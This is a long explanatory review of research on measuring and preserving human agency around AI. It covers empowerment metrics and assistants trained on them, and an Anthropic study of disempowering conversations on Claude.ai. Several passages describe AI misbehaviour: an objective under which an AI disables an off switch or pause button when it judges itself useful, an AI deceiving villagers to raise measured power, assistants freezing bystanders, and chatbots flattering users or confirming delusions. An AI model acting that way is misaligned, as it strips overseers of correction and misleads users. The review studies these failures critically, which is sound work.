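| The aggregate uses 2^(−ξI) for each person | Everyone counts alike, an all-powerful newcomer changes nothing, and equal delays do not change rankings, plus a condition against inequality or against some trade-offs | The size of ξ |

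They call the discounted probability a pragmatic choice, because stricter axioms would be hard to defend. They prefer squaring the probability because it makes the scale symmetrical, so that full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k bits and pure chance among them gives −log₂ k bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 paper justifies it better, by deriving it from the condition about independent matters. For example, someone who can choose among four rooms and, separately, between two meals has eight combinations available, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits is the sum of 2 bits for the room and 1 bit for the meal.

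The proof is only as convincing as its axioms, and the preference for reliability is open to challenge. Suppose one student could train as a dancer or a doctor, with a 50% chance of succeeding in whichever she chose. Another will certainly become a clerk and can't become anything else. Counting only these careers, the first student's power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit and the second's is 0, so the student with no choice counts as more powerful. The first would need about a 71% chance in each career to score as high as the second. Someone who, like Mill, values agency because it lets people choose their own plan of life could reasonably reject that ranking.

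### Measuring influence from records

These calculations require a model of what would happen if people acted differently, and nobody has a reliable one for a whole society. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure called goal revelation, which researchers could estimate from a system's records. It is the amount an observer could learn about what a person wanted by watching what happened. Goal revelation is zero if outcomes are the same whatever people want.

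They prove a lower limit on goal revelation that depends on two rates. One, p, is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other, q, is how often an outcome satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. If people are equally likely to hold each goal, goal revelation is at least

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the residents of two cities pursue the same ten goals equally often and attain them 90% of the time. In one city, each request leads to exactly one of the ten outcomes, so q is 10% and goal revelation is at least 2.5 bits, out of a possible 3.3. In the other, the system provides the same nine outcomes to everybody, whatever they ask for. Chin and colleagues would call these outcomes foregone conclusions. In that city q is 90%, the same as the attainment rate, so goal revelation is 0.

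The method requires somebody to record what each person was trying to do, which is easier for a request to a chatbot than for a wish about the national budget. A system that reliably gave people the wrong thing would also score above zero, so researchers would need to check that p is higher than q.

Different measures can also rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and found that empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation highest in 57.8% of the environments. In these simulations every outcome was one of the person's possible goals and no controls were mislabelled, so agreement could be lower where those conditions don't hold.

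### What the numbers leave out

Heitzig and Potham's list of goals deals with the useless switches, but it does not show which goals matter more, because their axioms require every goal to count equally. Suppose a resident of the well-kept country can attain 100 household goals and can also help to replace the system that runs the country. If she loses the ability to replace it, her power falls from log₂ 101 to log₂ 100, a loss of 0.014 bits. Being able to paint a bench in any of ten colours could easily make up for that if the list treated each colour as a separate goal, so her measured power could rise even as she lost influence over how the country is run. An AI that predicted further losses once nobody could replace it would give the change more weight, but only because of those later losses.

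Measuring agency by the goals in an AI's model can miss people's ability to originate new futures, because the model may leave out goals they would come up with. In the town with the disused railway station, suppose the model contains five uses for the building and residents could achieve any of them. They have log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the council sells the land where the tracks used to run, they still have 2.3 bits, because running trains again was not one of the five uses. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every situation in the model as a possible goal, so that no separate list is needed. This would still leave out whatever the model cannot represent, and the most original ideas are the most likely to be missing.

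The measures also do not show whether people can revise their purposes. Individual power depends on whether someone would attain a goal if she pursued it, not on whether she could ever come to want it. In the country of gardeners, a resident might find teachers, instruments and an audience if she wanted to devote her life to music. Her capability for music would therefore be high, even though the system makes sure she never wants it. The measures would also fully count an off switch that any resident could press but none will ever want to press.

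A longer list of goals would not help either, because it would only list things a person might want, and revising a purpose means changing from one want to another. Daniel, who slowly learned to love jazz, and Elsa, whose cult forced her to love it, could have the same capabilities before and after their tastes changed. A measure that distinguished them would have to include how their wants changed, as Kanwal and Tran try to do with their constraints on influence.

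People's agency also depends on how well they understand their situation. Suppose the AI secretly switches the rooms, so that the kitchen door leads to the library and the other doors also lead to the wrong rooms. Each door still leads to exactly one room, and the woman's empowerment is still 2 bits, but she never gets the room she wants until she discovers the change. Until then, her choices affect where she goes but she cannot direct the outcome, so she does not have the causal relevance that the criterion requires.

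Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this case better because it uses a model of how people really behave, and it can also allow for confusion. If someone is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one, then with 4 options she succeeds 77% of the time and has 1.2 bits of power. With 9 options she has about 1.5 bits, but with 100 she succeeds only 9% of the time and her power falls to −0.25 bits. A perfectly accurate chooser with 100 options would have 6.6 bits of empowerment.

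But the result is only as accurate as the AI's model of her. If the AI wrongly assumes that she understands the controls, it will overstate her power. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that an AI could raise measured power by misleading people. Suppose villagers will repair a dam only if they expect most of their neighbours to help. An AI might make the repair more likely by falsely telling each of them that the others had agreed, which would increase the capability of every villager who wanted a working dam.

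*Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes. In the hall, a woman who wrongly thinks two of four working doors are locked has 2 bits of objective empowerment and 1 bit of subjective empowerment. If the AI chooses her room while she believes she is choosing among all four, she has 0 objective bits and 2 subjective bits. Mitelut and colleagues feared people would end up in this position. Researchers could look for such gaps by asking users what would happen if they chose differently, then having some of them try it.

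## Can an AI system be trained to preserve human agency?

A measure of agency can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, developers score an AI's actions, and the AI learns to favour actions that score well. If the score rises when a person gains influence over what happens next, the AI should learn to give that person influence. Researchers had already trained small systems to increase people's empowerment when Mitelut and colleagues proposed a separate objective for agency in 2023.

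An assistant usually tries to work out what a person wants and then helps her get it, which goes wrong if it guesses badly. If boxes block a hallway and the assistant wrongly thinks she is going to the kitchen, it may clear a path there by stacking the boxes in front of the library. An assistant that tries to increase her empowerment doesn't need to know where she is going. It has a reason to open the way to both rooms, and it leaves her to walk there herself.

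### Blocks and a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward

R = R₀ + c × E,

where R₀ covers everything unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, E is an estimate of her empowerment, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side of her. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square she wanted to reach. Du and colleagues compared their method with goal inference, in which the assistant updates its guess about her goal as she moves. They ran 100 trials of each:

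| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. She waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information about her goal, so she stayed stuck. The empowerment method was slower, but it avoided this failure because it did not rely on guessing her goal.

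Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate during play, so the researchers instead used the spread of the craft's final positions across ten random simulated futures.

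Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the new copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggest that the new copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so it scores well, but the player can't land. The substitute measure made this failure easier because it measured where the craft could go, regardless of whether the player's commands took it there.

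### Predicting the future with and without a person's action

Random simulations work poorly in complicated environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with two learned predictors. Both estimate how likely a later situation is, but only one of them knows what the person has just done. Training repeats four steps:

1. The assistant and a simulated person act together, and the system records what happens.
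2. The predictors learn from these records to tell situations that really followed from unrelated ones.
3. The assistant receives a reward of log P(later situation | present situation, her action) − log P(later situation | present situation).
4. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards.

Suppose a door is 20% likely to open overall but 80% likely to open if the person has just pressed a button. If she presses it and the door opens, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. If the assistant would have opened the door whatever she did, both probabilities are 100% and the reward is zero.

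On the grid with two blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitates human players in the person's role. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
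|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Waiting and using the pot she chose made her choice matter more.

Myers and colleagues also prove that empowerment over a long enough period sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. They assume that the person can eventually reach every situation and is equally likely to want any of them, so the proof guarantees nothing for someone with one particular goal. Their experiments did not include real people.

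### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of code and then have to find the one wrong assumption in it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

One way to train a coding assistant is to cut a finished program at a random point and have a language model estimate how likely each following piece of text was. These probabilities are multiplied together, stopping just before the product falls below a threshold. The assistant then learns to write the text up to that point and stop. With a threshold of 80% and probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 50%, the first three pieces have a combined probability of 94%, but the fourth would reduce it to 47%, so the assistant learns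 to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. Nobody has to rate its suggestions or tell it what the program is for.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competition problems, with one of Google's Gemma models as the programmer. The same model had written the programs they used for training. Their baselines included the original assistants, with and without a cap on suggestion length, and assistants trained to produce suggestions of fixed or random length. For an assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.1, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best baseline.

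Next, 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One used the new method, and the other was the original model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Fourteen people (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, against 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Because the new assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer in total, about 17 per person, against 21.

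People evidently liked an assistant that did less, but none of these measures shows whether they had more control over the finished program. The version they tried also had a threshold of about 6%, compared with 80% in the main simulations, so it could keep writing past more points where the programmer had a decision to make.

The method also treats predictable choices as unimportant. A programmer writing software to screen job applicants might be about to rank them by years of experience, as many would. The assistant could fill in that line because it is predictable, even though it may be the most consequential line in the program. She can still reject the suggestion, but she has less reason to stop and think of another way to rank people. An assistant trained this way is better at protecting the unusual ideas a programmer already has than at helping her come up with new ones.

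### Helping one person at another's expense

So far, each assistant has served one person with nobody else present. Yang and colleagues add a bystander, who shares the environment with the user but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving her colleagues with fewer options. Yang and colleagues measure loss relative to a reference assistant that acts at random.

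They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. Write η for how many more trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the reference, with later ones counting for less. Write ε for the most the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses empowerment overall if

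η × δ > ε.

If the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits in each of 10 extra trade-offs and gains at most 2 bits in total elsewhere, the net loss is at least 1 bit. This result is little more than subtraction, and experiments are needed to measure how often trained assistants make such trade-offs.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of a small grid, where the user and the bystander walk to their goals and the assistant rearranges boxes. They used 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts:

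| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no statistically significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the layouts alone can't explain the harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her.

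Greater capability did not always cause more harm. Among assistants trained on empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

The assistants harmed bystanders in different ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. This assistant did nothing to the bystander, but one acting at random would sometimes have moved the boxes and let her out.

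The choice of reference also affects the last row. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, so it is easy to beat. The 27% might have been higher if the reference were an assistant that never froze anyone. The rates measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much they lost.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. A company that sold such an assistant would have to persuade its customers to accept worse service to benefit people who aren't customers.

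### Power over the long term

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to serve everyone in its environment and to consider the future as well as the present. They start from their measure of a population's power at one time, P, which gives the most weight to the people with the least power. In a simple version of their objective, the AI gives each situation s a disempowerment score:

X(s) = 2^(−P(s)) + γ × (the average of X at the next step),

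where γ is again a discount slightly below 1. Lower scores are better. One year's contribution is 1 if P is 0 bits, ½ if it is 1 bit, and ¼ if it is 2 bits. Ignoring γ, two years at 1 bit score ½ + ½ = 1, while a year at 2 bits followed by a year at 0 bits scores 1.25. The AI therefore prefers steady power to a good year that people pay for later.

The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to X^(−β), where X is the average score after that action and lower scores are better. If two actions lead to scores of 2 and 4, it chooses the first 67% of the time with β = 1 and 97% with β = 5. It would choose the first every time only if β were infinite.

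Heitzig and Potham have the AI maximise power only "softly" in this way because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and the AI's model of the world will contain errors. An AI that always took the highest-scoring action might push those missing aspects to extremes, or choose actions that only look empowering.

However, softness has drawbacks. An AI that takes the worse action 3% of the time has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 similar decisions. It will almost never take an action it scores as 1,000 times worse. But if a mistake in its model makes a disastrous action look far better than the alternatives, a soft maximiser will choose it nearly every time, just as a strict one would.

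### Confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham predict many kinds of behaviour from this objective, with very different amounts of support:

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Fetches a key, unlocks a door and steps aside | Simulated, in five runs with one person |
| Offers people a limited number of options | Proved for one person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation before acting | Proved for one person choosing between two commands |
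| Commits itself in advance to responding in certain ways | Proved for one perfectly rational person |
| Allows people to pause it but not to destroy it | Proved in a small model, for most settings |
| Shares resources equally and follows social norms | Conjectured |
| Gains power for itself, or misleads people about one another | Conjectured |

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and a person whose goal lay behind a locked door. The robot didn't know her goal, but in all five runs it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of her way. It is encouraging that nobody had to reward these steps separately, but the simulated world was tiny.

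Such an AI might avoid irreversible mistakes by asking the user to confirm her commands. Suppose she gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. An AI that acts at once does what she wants 90% of the time. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her two answers differ, it eventually does what she wants 98.8% of the time. Asking for a second confirmation would raise this to 99.9%, but the extra delay would lose more value than the added accuracy gained. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the AI to ask once and then obey. They add that waiting before an irreversible action is useful in itself, because the user keeps her choice for longer.

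Their result about off switches is less reassuring. In their model, a person has some power without the AI and more with its help. The AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often, or thinks they would lose too much power while it was paused. So whether the AI accepts correction depends on how useful it thinks it is. This is a problem because people need an off switch most when an AI's judgment is wrong, and it may be wrong about its own usefulness.

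Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to split resources equally whenever a person's power grows steadily with what they receive. The AI might divide money equally between two patients but give a single course of medicine to one of them if half a course would cure neither.

### People who want fewer options

Myers and colleagues point out that a couple with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that obstructs people from having children. Taking out a mortgage or entering a monastery also closes off options, and people choose these things partly because they are binding. If a couple could spend the next decade in eight ways and a child would leave them four, an assistant that counted only those options would record a loss of 1 bit. Even if it never refused to help, it could discourage them from having a child, for example by repeatedly mentioning cheap flights.

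Heitzig and Potham can answer that being a parent is itself a goal, and that their AI would eventually obey the couple because they couldn't become parents otherwise. This answer works if the AI's model includes the things that only parents can do. If the model described holidays in detail and family life only briefly, the AI would still count parenthood as mostly a loss.

Another answer is for the AI to learn what people want and give those goals more weight. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, and Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the weights change as the AI learns. But this brings back the problem that Carroll and colleagues identified, because an AI that serves people's current wants can gain by changing them into wants that are easier to satisfy. Giving all goals equal weight avoids this problem but ignores which ones people care about.

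### Taking options from one person to help another

An AI that protects people's power may have to limit the power of some of them. In one version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can reach any of k goals for certain adds 1/k to the disempowerment score. Suppose Maria can reach 32 goals and Tom can reach 2. Taking 24 goals away from Maria raises the score by 0.094, while giving Tom a third goal lowers it by 0.167. An AI trying to minimise the score would therefore make this trade if it could help Tom only at Maria's expense.

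Many people would approve of some redistribution from Maria to Tom, and taxes have a similar effect. But Maria can't vote to remove the formula, as she could a government that taxed her too heavily.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to withhold the means of self-harm unless it is fairly sure that a person won't use them, and to be stricter about the means of harming others. This seems right for explosives, but by the same reasoning the AI could deny people a motorcycle, or a permit for a demonstration that might turn violent, because of what it predicted they might do.

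### Errors in the model of people

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave, which they call "wishful thinking". The opposite error would also be dangerous, because an AI that wrongly expected people to press the pause button all the time, perhaps by accident, might disable it.

Even an AI with all the facts may not reach a single prediction of what a person will do. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a person can keep taking a reward or give it up for good. Taking it is better, but the equations allow the AI to predict that she will take it 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. All three predictions are consistent, because a person who expects to choose badly later has less reason to choose well now. The AI's estimate of her power depends on which prediction it uses.

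### An AI that makes itself needed

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts only human power, so it does not directly limit the AI's power. They give the example of an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the AI can understand, so that people gain a little power while the AI gains a lot. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people become more powerful too. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, it would be a form of relative disempowerment.

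Dependence makes the problem worse. As people stop practising what the AI does for them, they can do less without it, so a pause would harm them more. The AI's calculation would then favour disabling the pause button more strongly. An AI could therefore increase people's measured power every year and still become impossible for anyone to switch off.

Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a small probability that it will later start acting at random or even minimising people's power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it, and probably to leave the off switch working. This protection would depend on developers choosing a high enough probability and keeping the assumption in place.

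People could also deliberately misuse these methods. Myers and colleagues note that reversing one sign in their objective would produce an assistant that reduces a person's empowerment, and someone could use such an assistant against political opponents. Ellis and colleagues mention that someone might train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, although they think their method avoids this risk.

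Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to try to make their approach fail. One useful test would give the AI a false model in which people are almost helpless without it, then check whether it still lets them pause it. If it disabled the pause button, developers would have to protect pausing with a separate rule that the AI could not weigh against its estimate of human power.

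## Do today's AI assistants preserve their users' agency?

Anthropic and OpenAI already have rules about accepting correction. Each company publishes a document describing how its assistants should behave and trains them to follow it. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

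Claude's first priority under its constitution is to avoid undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including a decision by Anthropic to shut it down. The new Model Spec goes slightly further by requiring OpenAI's models to actively support people who try to oversee, correct or shut them down, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An assistant that followed either rule would accept a shutdown however useful it considered itself, unlike the AI that Heitzig and Potham describe.

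### Rules about the user's own choices

To OpenAI, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI already wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025).

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions literally, or tries only to win immediate approval, will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she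 has already made.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example similar to Alice and the fast food. A user asks ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks it for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he says yes. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing. Heitzig and Potham predict almost exactly this behaviour from an AI that maximises human power, which would ask once and then obey. Asking once may be too weak a safeguard for Alice, who told her assistant to refuse such requests because she expected to want the food.

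Assistants can also affect people's ability to revise their purposes. If a user has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat and then asks about a Supreme Court decision, he should get the arguments of both sides unless he explicitly asked for a partisan view. If he got only the arguments he was likely to enjoy, he would be satisfied but less likely to find a reason to change his mind.

The constitution lists people's autonomy and right to self-determination among its values. It differs from the Model Spec more in form than on this point. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape Claude's character. He also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious and so give a model little help with hard cases.

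OpenAI describes its new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults, and users or developers can generally override the Spec's defaults. This lets a user tell her assistant to write the email and stop asking questions. But it could also let a company that builds a dating app on OpenAI's model switch off behaviour that would help its customers think for themselves.

### Who may concentrate power?

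Both companies also have rules about power over society. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

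OpenAI's nearest equivalent is one of its "red lines", the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped (OpenAI, 2025). The company promises not to allow uses of its models that manipulate people, undermine their autonomy or erode their participation in civic life. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in 2026.

OpenAI's red line is a promise by the company, while the passage in the constitution is a request that the model itself refuse. Claude therefore has to judge which uses of power are legitimate, and if it judges badly, it could obstruct a properly elected government. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it relies more on the company. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but only OpenAI can write the Spec's highest-level rules, which no user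 or developer can override.

None of this shows how the assistants behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. Researchers have to study how assistants behave with real users to find out whether the assistants preserve agency.

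### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study to try this. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant leaves its user "situationally disempowered". They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

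In the researchers' example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Her assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might instead pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, have the assistant write her public comment and send one that doesn't express her view.

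A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. Doctors always have this potential because they control which medicines patients can get and much of what patients understand about their own health, but a good doctor uses that position for the patient's benefit.

Claude models did the rating. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, and conversations with users who intended harm. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion:

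| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe | Most common mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant supports questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions unchallenged | It confirms delusions or invents information | Flattering agreement with what the user already believes |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | She systematically leaves moral judgment to it | Verdicts on people's character |
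| Actions | She regularly delegates some significant decisions | She delegates many decisions in several areas of life | Complete scripts for her to use |

Severe potential was rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was less common, although each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers point out that even these rates would affect many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

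The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly to talk about her marriage.

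### Users who asked for it

In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. They described technical faults and coincidences at work, and the assistant told them that these were evidence of a conspiracy. The assistant rarely invented claims outright. Usually the user proposed a belief, the assistant agreed, and the user then built a more elaborate belief on it, so most of these conversations became more extreme.

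In other conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had behaved badly. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Another group of users had the assistant write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. It supplied the exact words and emojis, told them how many hours to wait before replying, and had the next message ready when they came back.

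The users in these conversations nearly always asked for what they got, which makes the word "disempowerment" harder to apply. The researchers accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. A woman who asks for a message ending a relationship may have thought about it for months and dislike writing. She is like Carla, the loan officer who reads every file and finds nothing to change. Another user, whose transcript could look very similar, sends the same message because the assistant told her to. She is more like Anna, who signs everything unread.

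The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. Some ended relationships, filed documents or moved house, and most still believed what the assistant had confirmed. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Typically, they sent a message the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

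These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could count a case only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend may never tell the assistant. The researchers detected no case in the December conversations of a user whose actual value judgments had been distorted, but users are least likely to report this kind of harm, just as the residents of the country of gardeners would not complain that the system had made them love gardens.

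Both potential and actual disempowerment were generally more common among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Some dependent users asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. An assistant that refused to tell such a person what to do might protect her independence when she had a greater need for help. The researchers agree that in a crisis a user's immediate safety should come first.

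### How reliable are the ratings?

The researchers found that more than 95% of the Opus ratings were within one level of the human ones. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because there are only four levels and a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is 1,140. If the rater wrongly labelled one in 3,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of those 1,140 would be false cases, nearly half the total. The first stage also caused errors in the other direction by removing about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or a risk factor such as dependence.

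The researchers found some mistakes in their own classifications, such as counting some users who made Claude call them master among those who treated Claude as a master. They warn that their results are not precise estimates. The differences between topics are more trustworthy than the exact rates, because a rater's errors would have to vary a great deal by topic to explain a difference between less than 1% and 8%.

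Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked, led this study of its own product, used its own models as judges, and had an obvious interest in low rates. But the study reports several results that are awkward for Anthropic, and Raymond Douglas, one of the outside authors, had co-written the main paper on gradual disempowerment, so he had no obvious reason to play the problem down. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to different assistants, but until someone does, the rates describe only one company's users in one week.

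### A rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic stores for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

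The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took several months, and a sudden jump would be more likely if the new models were the only cause. People were also talking to Claude about personal matters more often, which explains part of the rise but not all of it, because the rates also went up within the riskiest topics.

The rise may also reflect a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 complaints about broken code and 20 conversations with the potential to disempower, a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 20 now make up 3.3%. The rate has risen by two thirds even though nothing has changed for the users at risk. The same could happen within a single topic if the assistant made fewer simple mistakes there.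 The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause, and this evidence is not enough to identify one.

### Why approval is a poor guide

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up from users than the average conversation did. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

Approval was also above average when users had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. The low approval is partly a product of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. The contrast still matters because, unlike users who regret a message, those who have come to believe something false don't know they have a reason to give it a thumbs down.

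Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question, so these ratings do not prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Some may have given a thumbs up because they liked the assistant's warmth, despite its judgment of their husband.

Training assistants on such ratings would be a problem. Developers often use people's judgments to train a preference model, a program that scores possible answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The researchers therefore tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

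The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of answers.

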